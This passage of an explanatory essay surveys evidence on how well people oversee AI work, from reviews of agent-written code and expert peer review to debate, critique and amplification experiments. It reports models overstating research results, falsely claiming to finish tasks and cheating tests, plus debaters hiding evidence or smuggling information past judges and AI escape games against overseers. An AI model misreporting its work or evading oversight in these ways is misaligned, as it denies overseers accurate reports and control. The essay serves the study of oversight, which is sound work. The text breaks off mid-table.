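Lighter review would matter less if agents' changes were better to begin with. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 merged human-written ones in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and in some comparisons were less likely. But people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and researchers can trace a bug to a change only after someone has found the bug. A defect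 that causes no visible error, like the rounded price, could remain in the code for years without counting against the agent.

### What reviewers at Microsoft report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at Microsoft whether they feel able to do the job of reviewing, which pull request records can't show. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them selected for reviewing unusually many changes. In July and August 2026, they then emailed a survey to a random sample of 28,130 people who had recently commented in the company's code repositories. They used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished.

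The survey asked people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding how often they met certain problems now compared with then:

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The respondent reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The respondent felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
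| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description didn't give the needed context | 20% | 47% |

In addition, 56% agreed that review leaves them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed.

Each respondent saw only some of these questions, so about 240 to 320 people answered each one, roughly 1% of those emailed. People with complaints may have been keener to answer, and those with the longest review queues may not have had time. The answers also rely on memory. Still, the survey asked people to compare their own reviewing at two times, and self-ratings were useful for such within-person comparisons in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

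Respondents reported that descriptions had improved and that, overall, changes lacked evidence of testing about as often as before. They didn't simply say that everything had got worse, which is a reason to take their negative answers seriously. However, interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often left out why the author had made a change, and that some AI-written tests checked nothing important. A change can therefore come with more supporting material without being much easier to judge.

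Several of the explanations from the first section appear in these answers. Reviewers have less time for each line because changes are larger and more numerous, and 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Deadlines and targets add pressure, and one interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". When authors can't explain their own changes, the work is harder to judge, however much time the reviewer has.

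Reviewers can also rely less on an author's track record. Interviewees used to review a change more lightly if its author was experienced and usually wrote code that worked. They can no longer tell how much of a change the author wrote, or even read. One said that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work. Anthropic suggested the opposite pattern for agents, with people checking less as they gain experience.

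Some errors got through anyway. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke email viewing for nearly everyone. The team noticed only after the change had been merged into the shared code. Interviewees said such changes often pass their tests and fix a local problem, so recognising the damage requires understanding the wider system.

### The move to design and intent

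In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. 57% said they were now more selective about what they looked at within a change, and 36% said they now more often judged how risky a change was before deciding how much attention to give it.

Interviewees gave two reasons for the shift. Some trusted AI reviewers to catch the small problems, which freed them to think about the design. Others had more code than they could read, so they had to choose what to review. Both groups would give the same answer in the survey, though the first may be providing better oversight than before and the second may only be doing what it can.

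Either way, the shift lets the rounding error through unless an AI reviewer catches it. A human reviewer who looks only at design and intent will approve the change, as would someone who reads only the plan.

By respondents' own accounts, using AI for review has not relieved the pressure. Of the 2,590 respondents, 82% had used it for review. Most of these users said it improved quality (78%, against 4% who said it made quality worse) and speed (68% against 11%). Yet they found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who hadn't used it, most likely because people with long queues turn to AI for help.

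Review queues can grow even when AI makes each review faster. If AI cuts the time per review by 30% but the number of changes rises by 50%, total review time rises by 5%. When they used AI, 54% of respondents found at least half the time that its comments missed important issues, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient. Newman and colleagues found ways that developers dealt with most problems of AI review, such as giving the tool project-specific instructions, but found no helpful strategy for overreliance.

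Interviewees complained that code authors repeated mistakes and ignored reviewers' comments, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that the heavy reviewers they interviewed encounter these problems more often, and that many of them worked on old code that AI tools handle badly. If so, the burden falls mainly on a small group of experienced people, and a company that looks only at averages could miss it.

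### Why reviewers skim

Agarwal and colleagues looked for causes in what practitioners write about code review. They used AI models to label the arguments in 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, then worked out by hand how the claimed causes and effects fit together. They produced hypotheses but did not test them. Many of the posts come from companies selling review tools, and AI may have written some of them.

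Writers usually start with volume, saying that agents multiply the code each developer produces, while the time available for reading it grows only with the number of reviewers. People then either skim or spend more of their day reviewing. Spending more time on review is also a problem, because many programmers enjoy writing code more than reading it. One wrote that a few hours of reading AI-generated code was more tiring than spending twice as long writing code. Unlike approval fatigue, this tiredness comes from demanding work that people lose the will to do well, so removing trivial prompts would not help much.

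Practitioners also blame the code's appearance. Agents write tidy, conventional code, and reviewers used to treat tidiness as a sign that the author had been careful. As one writer put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". In the review-time model, polish leads reviewers to underestimate the chance of an error or overestimate how easily they would see one, and either mistake makes them stop too soon. Some writers say they have learned to distrust polished code and read it line by line, which is slower but finds more. This suggests that reviewers can correct for the effect of polish once they know about it.

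The remaining cause is that nobody may know why the code is the way it is. A reviewer can ask a colleague about odd code, but often has to infer the purpose of an agent's code from the code itself, which leaves no independent standard to judge it against. Rahman and colleagues heard a similar complaint when they surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these were missing, reviewers had to supply them, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

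Some practitioners fear that these causes reinforce one another. Careful review is one way people learn how a system works, so a team that skims this year will understand its code less well next year and find it harder to review. The Microsoft records from 2015 make this plausible, because reviewers' comments became more useful over their first few reviews of a file. The 2026 survey is less clear, with 43% of respondents saying that review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code and 38% disagreeing.

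## How much experts catch when they audit difficult work

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, even advanced programmers failed to resolve many of the silent defects. Long before AI agents existed, studies at medical journals came close to testing whether people with much deeper expertise, and hours instead of minutes, would catch nearly everything. Researchers planted errors in manuscripts, sent them to experienced reviewers and counted how many errors the reviewers reported.

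### Errors planted in manuscripts

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

Some of these reviewers had to sign their reports, and some did not know who had written the paper. Neither condition changed how many weaknesses they found. If pressure to be fast were the main problem, signing might be expected to make reviewers look harder, but a signature carries little risk when nobody will find out what they missed. One group did not know it was in a study and did no better than the rest, so the low detection rate is probably not due to people making less effort for a staged exercise.

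A larger trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors each time.

All three papers described randomised trials. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, where something other than chance influences who gets which treatment. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

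Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to recommend rejecting the paper, in which case the 30% understates what they could have found. Stopping early cannot explain the results of reviewers who did not recommend rejection, because they found even fewer errors. At least 30% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper, although the researchers thought all three papers should be rejected.

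The number of errors in the work also matters. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of noticing each of nine major errors, they would notice at least one 95% of the time. If the work had only one error, as the billing job did, they would miss it 71% of the time. Expert reviewers can therefore be fairly good at recognising bad work but poor at finding the one mistake in good work. As agents improve, more of their work will be good work with a single mistake.

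### What a day of training adds

The BMJ trial also tested whether training helps. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a full-day workshop, others received a package to study at home, and a control group got neither. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, give the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found afterwards:

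| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months later | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, about six months after training | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find almost one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. By the third paper the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The control group had improved, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to find, and the trained reviewers had not got worse. Less able reviewers were also more likely to drop out, which would have raised the later averages.

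More than 80% of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve, but the improvement was much smaller than they expected. The programmers were similarly overconfident in their checks.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials and concludes that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews. In its only figures for error detection, reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures come from a single study and closely match the last round of the BMJ trial, so they are probably the same data.

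Expertise may still help. Schroter and colleagues note that earlier observational research linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. Such training takes far longer than a day, and people who seek it out may have been better reviewers to begin with.

### Mathematics: ten proofs, then 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should suit expert review better than medicine does. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is one of their examples of a crisp task.

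Checking proofs is slow. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten research-level problems for AI systems in an exercise called First Proof. OpenAI published attempts at all ten after what Scientific American called a weeklong sprint. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, its researchers chose the best of several attempts at some problems, and sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after experts had commented, to make it easier to verify.

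OpenAI had been confident of one proof that turned out to be wrong. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five others likely to be correct and that experts were still examining several more. OpenAI misjudged one proof even though it had only ten to check, had outside advice, and had staff who knew the fields of several of the problems well. The checking also took longer than the week of work that had produced the proofs.

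On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

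Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the serious errors found within a day, before anyone could have read most of the manuscripts. The way the error spread is more informative. A reviewer given only one of the two dependent papers could have checked every line of its argument and still approved a false result, because the mistake was in another paper.

Mathematicians make serious mistakes too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports on a search for counterexamples to statements in recent papers. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had an error with a simple repair. Close familiarity with a paper does not prevent such errors, since an author usually knows it better than any referee will. The true share could be higher,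 because a counterexample can expose a false statement but not a faulty proof of a true one.

Of 137 papers from August and September, only two (1.5%) had a major error, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. Gehrunger says many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop. However, these counts are small.

### What it costs to check a proof

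OpenAI's results were cheap to produce. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. An earlier release, from August 2026, contained ten results that filled 249 pages. Its stated computing cost was about $2,000 in total, or about $200 per result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

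There is no good measurement of how long experts need to check one of the manuscripts. The closest is a rough calculation by a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026). An AI company was willing to spend $5 million on having mathematicians read its papers, or about $7,000 a paper, which would buy perhaps seven days at an expert consultant's rates. This estimate is based on the budget, and a careful reading might take much more or less time. If seven days is right, 722 manuscripts need about 5,000 days of work, or 50 days each from 100 mathematicians. In practice, a handful of specialists would have to do most of the reading in each field.

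At those prices, checking would cost between 13 and 130 times as much as the computing behind the 372 results. But that comparison leaves out failed attempts, and OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. If failures cost as much as successes, the computing cost between $0.4 million and $4 million in total, and checking would cost from slightly more than the computing to 12 times as much.

Computers had already checked proofs for about 42% of the manuscripts. This greatly reduces the work of auditing them, but Leech and colleagues note that people still had to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

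Understanding the results takes longer than checking that they are correct. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, says that mathematicians will need years to understand the release. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could use them for many other things. Confirming each line of a proof without seeing why it works provides oversight of that proof but does little to prepare a referee to judge the next one.

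### AI research judged by people who knew the answer

AI research includes crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, and fuzzy ones, such as deciding what the results imply. Two evaluations in 2026 made the fuzzy tasks easier to judge by choosing questions that people had already worked on.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The human researchers then judged the results and rejected both.

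Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so someone who had only the write-ups would have rated the work more highly than someone who could compare it with the human method.

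Overstatement may be worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. If overstatement does increase with difficulty, a reviewer who relies on an agent's own account would have the least reliable information on the tasks that are hardest to check.

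The two evaluations suggest that experts can judge an agent's research well when they know the question closely, but the evidence is thin. Two rejected results cannot show how often such experts accept bad work or reject good work, and researchers may judge an approach harshly because it differs from their own.

This kind of review also takes a great deal of work, because somebody has to do the research before they can judge the agent's version of it. That effort is reasonable for finding out what an agent can do, but it makes no sense for supervising everyday work, since people mostly delegate questions they have not already answered.

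### An audit of a developer's safety claim

A developer's claim that its AI is safe is an imprecise judgement, with no known correct answer to check it against. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' intentions, was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this claim on October 20.

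METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. An assessment method gives a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. After such a result, the reviewer should be only 83% sure that the risk is low. The conclusion is probably right, but the assessment has added almost no support for it.

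METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable. A review that recorded only whether METR agreed would have left this out and looked like an endorsement of Anthropic's methods. Readers might then have relied on those methods for the next, stronger model.

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled expert with only the public report would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably, however long they spent reading it. Access can therefore change an expert's judgement about safety, though one review is not enough to tell how often withheld evidence is less favourable than the published evidence.

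### What limits experts

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that journal reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of just under two hours on each manuscript, with or without training. In the review-time model, a reviewer who finds 30% of errors in two hours would need about nine hours to find 80%. That estimate is optimistic, since there may be errors that a reviewer would never recognise. A journal that asked unpaid reviewers for nine hours per manuscript would lose many of them.

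Agents make this shortage worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether researchers understand the work they are responsible for. It argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more, though he presumably could still read and judge it.

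Sometimes even an auditor with every file in the company could not get the evidence that would settle the question. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely put a powerful AI system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these about the powerful system.

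Experts also look for the errors they know. The BMJ reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error, and anyone trained to assess a medical trial knows to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent building a test of whether a model secretly pursues its own aims might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model would learn from the filename that it was being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a human researcher is unlikely to make it, so a reviewer has little reason to check for it.

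Training can also make an agent's remaining errors harder to find. When developers train an agent on human approval, they correct the errors that people notice and leave the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and an expert catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in total. If training then removes errors of each kind at those rates, 5 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain, and the same expert catches only 28% of them.

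In this example, the expert's detection rate halves even though the expert is just as skilled and attentive. But the number of undetected errors also falls, from 45 to about 33, so a lower detection rate does not by itself mean that people are worse off. People are worse off if training teaches the agent to disguise its errors instead of avoiding them.

Adding experts helps less than expected because they tend to miss the same errors. The table compares two invented cases in which each reviewer finds, on average, 29% of nine errors, as in the BMJ trial. In one, every error is equally hard to find. In the other, each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three easy errors and an 8% chance of finding each of six hard ones.

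| Number of reviewers | Found by at least one, errors equally hard | Found by at least one, three easy and six hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 71% |

Even this assumes that reviewers differ by chance in what they notice. If they all learned from the same textbooks and share a blind spot, the tenth reviewer will miss the same errors as the first.

Pieces of evidence can share a weakness in the same way. Suppose a developer runs three safety tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all fail when it is, they will all miss the flaw about one time in 20. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem is likely to be worse when AI agents do the research, because agents built on the same model share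 training data and tend to make the same mistakes. An expert could find nothing wrong with any individual test and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

Whole fields can share a mistake for decades. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and asking more of them to review the idea would not have helped. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to argue that science progresses largely because later work exposes errors that experts missed, and that errors in safety research may not be corrected in time. If a company releases a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken assessment, the harm may come before anyone finds the mistake.

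## Experiments in which AI helps people judge

Journal reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors planted in manuscripts, and adding reviewers with the same training helps less than one might hope. Scalable oversight gives people an AI model that searches the work for flaws, argues about it or answers questions about its parts. Researchers hope this will help people judge work they could not judge alone.

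### Critique, debate and amplification

In critique, a model points out flaws in the work and a person decides which of them are real. For the billing job, the developer could give a second model the changed files and ask what might go wrong. The model might return ten comments. One might be that the new price column keeps only two decimal places, although some prices have four. The developer can confirm that in a minute. Reading the other nine comments takes time too, and some may describe flaws that don't exist.

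In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Suppose a developer is judging whether every customer will get the same bill after the move. One model argues that they will, citing the passing tests. The other quotes the line that creates the column and a price of $0.0125. Both quotations are genuine, so the developer only has to work out what the database does to that price, instead of checking thousands of lines of code.

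Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, trace the debate method to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. The method assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. It also needs at least one debater to notice the rounding, which two copies of the same model might both overlook.

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking a model many easier ones and combining the answers. The developer could make 40 calls, one for each edited file, asking where that file stores or calculates a price and to how many decimals. The combined list might have a dozen entries, and the column with two decimals would stand out. In the full proposal, called iterated amplification, AI developers use such combined answers to train a stronger model, which can then help with harder questions. But small errors add up. If each of the 40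 calls has a 1% chance of overlooking a price, there is a 33% chance that at least one does.

### Testing with a judge who knows less

To test these methods, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design, called sandwiching, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. Researchers check whether non-experts using the model can match the experts, or an answer key that stands in for them.

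Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022 in which the only help was a chat with an unreliable AI assistant. People who used it did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided.

Researchers can put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding information, such as the text a question is about. The judge is then in much the same position as a developer who has no time to read 4,000 lines of code. Researchers can also show the judge everything but choose one less capable than the models it judges. This is more like a developer who reads the crucial line and doesn't see what is wrong with it. The two designs have produced quite different results.

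### Critiques of summaries and code

In the first large trial of AI critiques with human evaluators, people looked for flaws in summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that they found more flaws when a model suggested some, without taking appreciably longer. The increase covered flaws of every severity but was largest for minor ones. People also rated the summaries lower when they had the model's help.

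Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came from the model's suggestions, and they edited only 15% of these. They used about as many suggestions as the number of flaws people found without help, so they reported fewer flaws of their own than unassisted people did. The suggestions may have already covered the flaws they would have found themselves, or they may have searched less once they had a list.

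In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a contractor and a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone but reported fewer false ones, so the people helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

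### Debates about a story the judge could not read

Kenton and colleagues write that in early experiments, debates of one or two rounds between human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on hard questions about a text.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates and skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question concerned a science-fiction story and had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

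For comparison, other judges dealt with a single adviser, who argued for an answer chosen at random and was therefore wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser. Debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was imperfect because the researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 and added the single adviser only in June, when a somewhat different group was taking part.

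Debate prevented one common mistake but not others. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser, who was hiding it. This didn't happen in debates, because the opposing debater could supply the evidence. But in 38% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round.

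When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with a single adviser, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when the adviser defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Today's models argue far better, so these figures are weak evidence about them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They got models to debate more effectively, partly by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive.

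| Debaters or adviser | Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought human judges close to the 89% accuracy that people who could read the text achieved on similar questions in an earlier study.

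Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. The model judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. In debates, being more persuasive helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. A single adviser had no opponent to expose any convincing but false arguments it made.

The single adviser is a deliberately harsh comparison, since few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time. The improvement over judges without help, from 60% to 88%, is more relevant to a reviewer deciding whether debate is worthwhile. That improvement depended on the software that verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

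### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains extend beyond hidden texts. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, covering reading, mathematics, code, logic, science and images. Every judge was a model, usually weaker than the debaters.

Judges did better with debate than with the randomly assigned single adviser throughout. When the researchers hid an article from the judges, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help. Judges did better still when they could read the article. On text questions where nothing was hidden, one weaker judge gained slightly from debate and another showed no clear gain. The weakest judge and a judge as capable as the debaters both did worse with debate than alone.

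In the story experiments, then, debate helped largely because two motivated readers searched the text and showed the judge the passages that mattered. The judge could have found these passages with access to the text and enough time. Similar help would be valuable to a developer who has an hour to review 4,000 lines of code. There is much weaker evidence that debate helps someone who has seen everything and still can't judge it.

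Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its own answer, as an agent does in practice. Judges then believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a debater chose its answer and an opponent argued against that answer, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, though slightly more likely to reject right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found clearer gains without hiding any information. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second instance of the same model, the critic, gave its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree with the solver, so neither had to argue for a position it found false.

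The researchers tried five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Compared with a single adviser defending its own solution, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. The improvement for one programming pair fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

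In the three pairs where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The critic in those pairs was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. In one of them, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it had a single adviser, but in only 31% when a critic joined. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

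The critic's opening statement produced nearly the whole gain without later rounds of argument, so one independent critique did about as well as a full debate and used fewer resources.

### How success changes as the gap widens

Oversight methods also have to keep working as the supervised model becomes more capable than the overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time.

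They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each stage has a smaller gap, but every stage has to succeed. At a total gap of 400 points, the estimates with the best number of stages were:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
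| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Success fell further at larger gaps.

Extra stages can help when the game favours the overseer, but they reduce the chance of success when it favours neither side. Suppose the overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher 50% of the time. Adding one intermediate model splits the gap into two stages of 200 points. The overseer wins each stage 76% of the time, and both 58% of the time. With four stages, the chance of winning all of them falls to 52%. In a game that favours neither side, the overseer succeeds 9% of the time with a single stage and 6% with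 two.

In the debate game, more capable judges did better on most sets of questions, while the debaters' capability made little difference, so the judge's ability seems to have been the main limit. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot.

All the players were models acting on instructions, and Engels and colleagues note that many of the code flaws would be obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how human reviewers would perform. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a method that works at today's gap will keep working at a larger one.

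### Persuasive falsehoods, selective truths and faulty checks

Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than falsehood, and recent evidence on that is mixed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to persuade people of true or false claims. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive for both. False claims did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. Arguing for true claims also helped models less than it helped human persuaders.

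No opponent took part in these conversations, and adding one may well restore some of the truth's advantage. But people who need help judging a piece of work are usually unsure about it, and in these conversations truth and falsehood persuaded unsure people equally well.

A debate can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways, so it can choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and in what order. In a debate about the billing job, a model could win honestly while mentioning only facts that make the agent look careful. The verdict would be right, but the developer might still trust the agent too much next time.

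Holland and colleagues analysed a formal version of debate in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and an opponent may challenge any of them. The judge has to tolerate small deviations from the true values. If the true value is 0.700 and the tolerance is 0.002, reports of 0.699 and 0.701 both pass, so the debater can convey something else by choosing between them. Each deviation reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for deviations that persist across several rounds, though this makes more work for the judge. They measured how much hidden information a debate can carry, but not how far that information would sway a person.

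Even honest help does little good if people do their checks wrongly. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed and rejects it at the first failure. A persuasive explanation does not count in a claim's favour unless the reviewer has checked something in it. In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule against requirements chosen at random.

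Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and violates one. Each random check has a 5% chance of finding the violation, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If the organiser wrongly fails 1% of correct entries, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 checks. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would be quicker and more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about hard exam questions. For some pairs of models, answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not. So passing a round of questioning is not dependable evidence that an answer is right.

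### Restoring judgement or replacing it

People can become more accurate with AI help without judging better. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a person working alone is right 70% of the time and gets half of the model's mistakes right. If the person copies the model, their accuracy rises by 20 points, but they no longer catch any of its mistakes. To tell whether AI help restores people's judgement or replaces it, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

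Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested AI help for human judges on the largest scale so far. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception, unsafe plans by agents, biased answers and factual errors. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

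Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often got different ones wrong. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. People's errors also overlapped less with the models' errors than Sonnet's and Gemini's overlapped with each other, so a human opinion added more than a second model's.

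The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, in random order, with short reasons. In the other, which is related to amplification, Gemini divided the question into subtasks and completed those it was confident about.

| Help | Accuracy on all items | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
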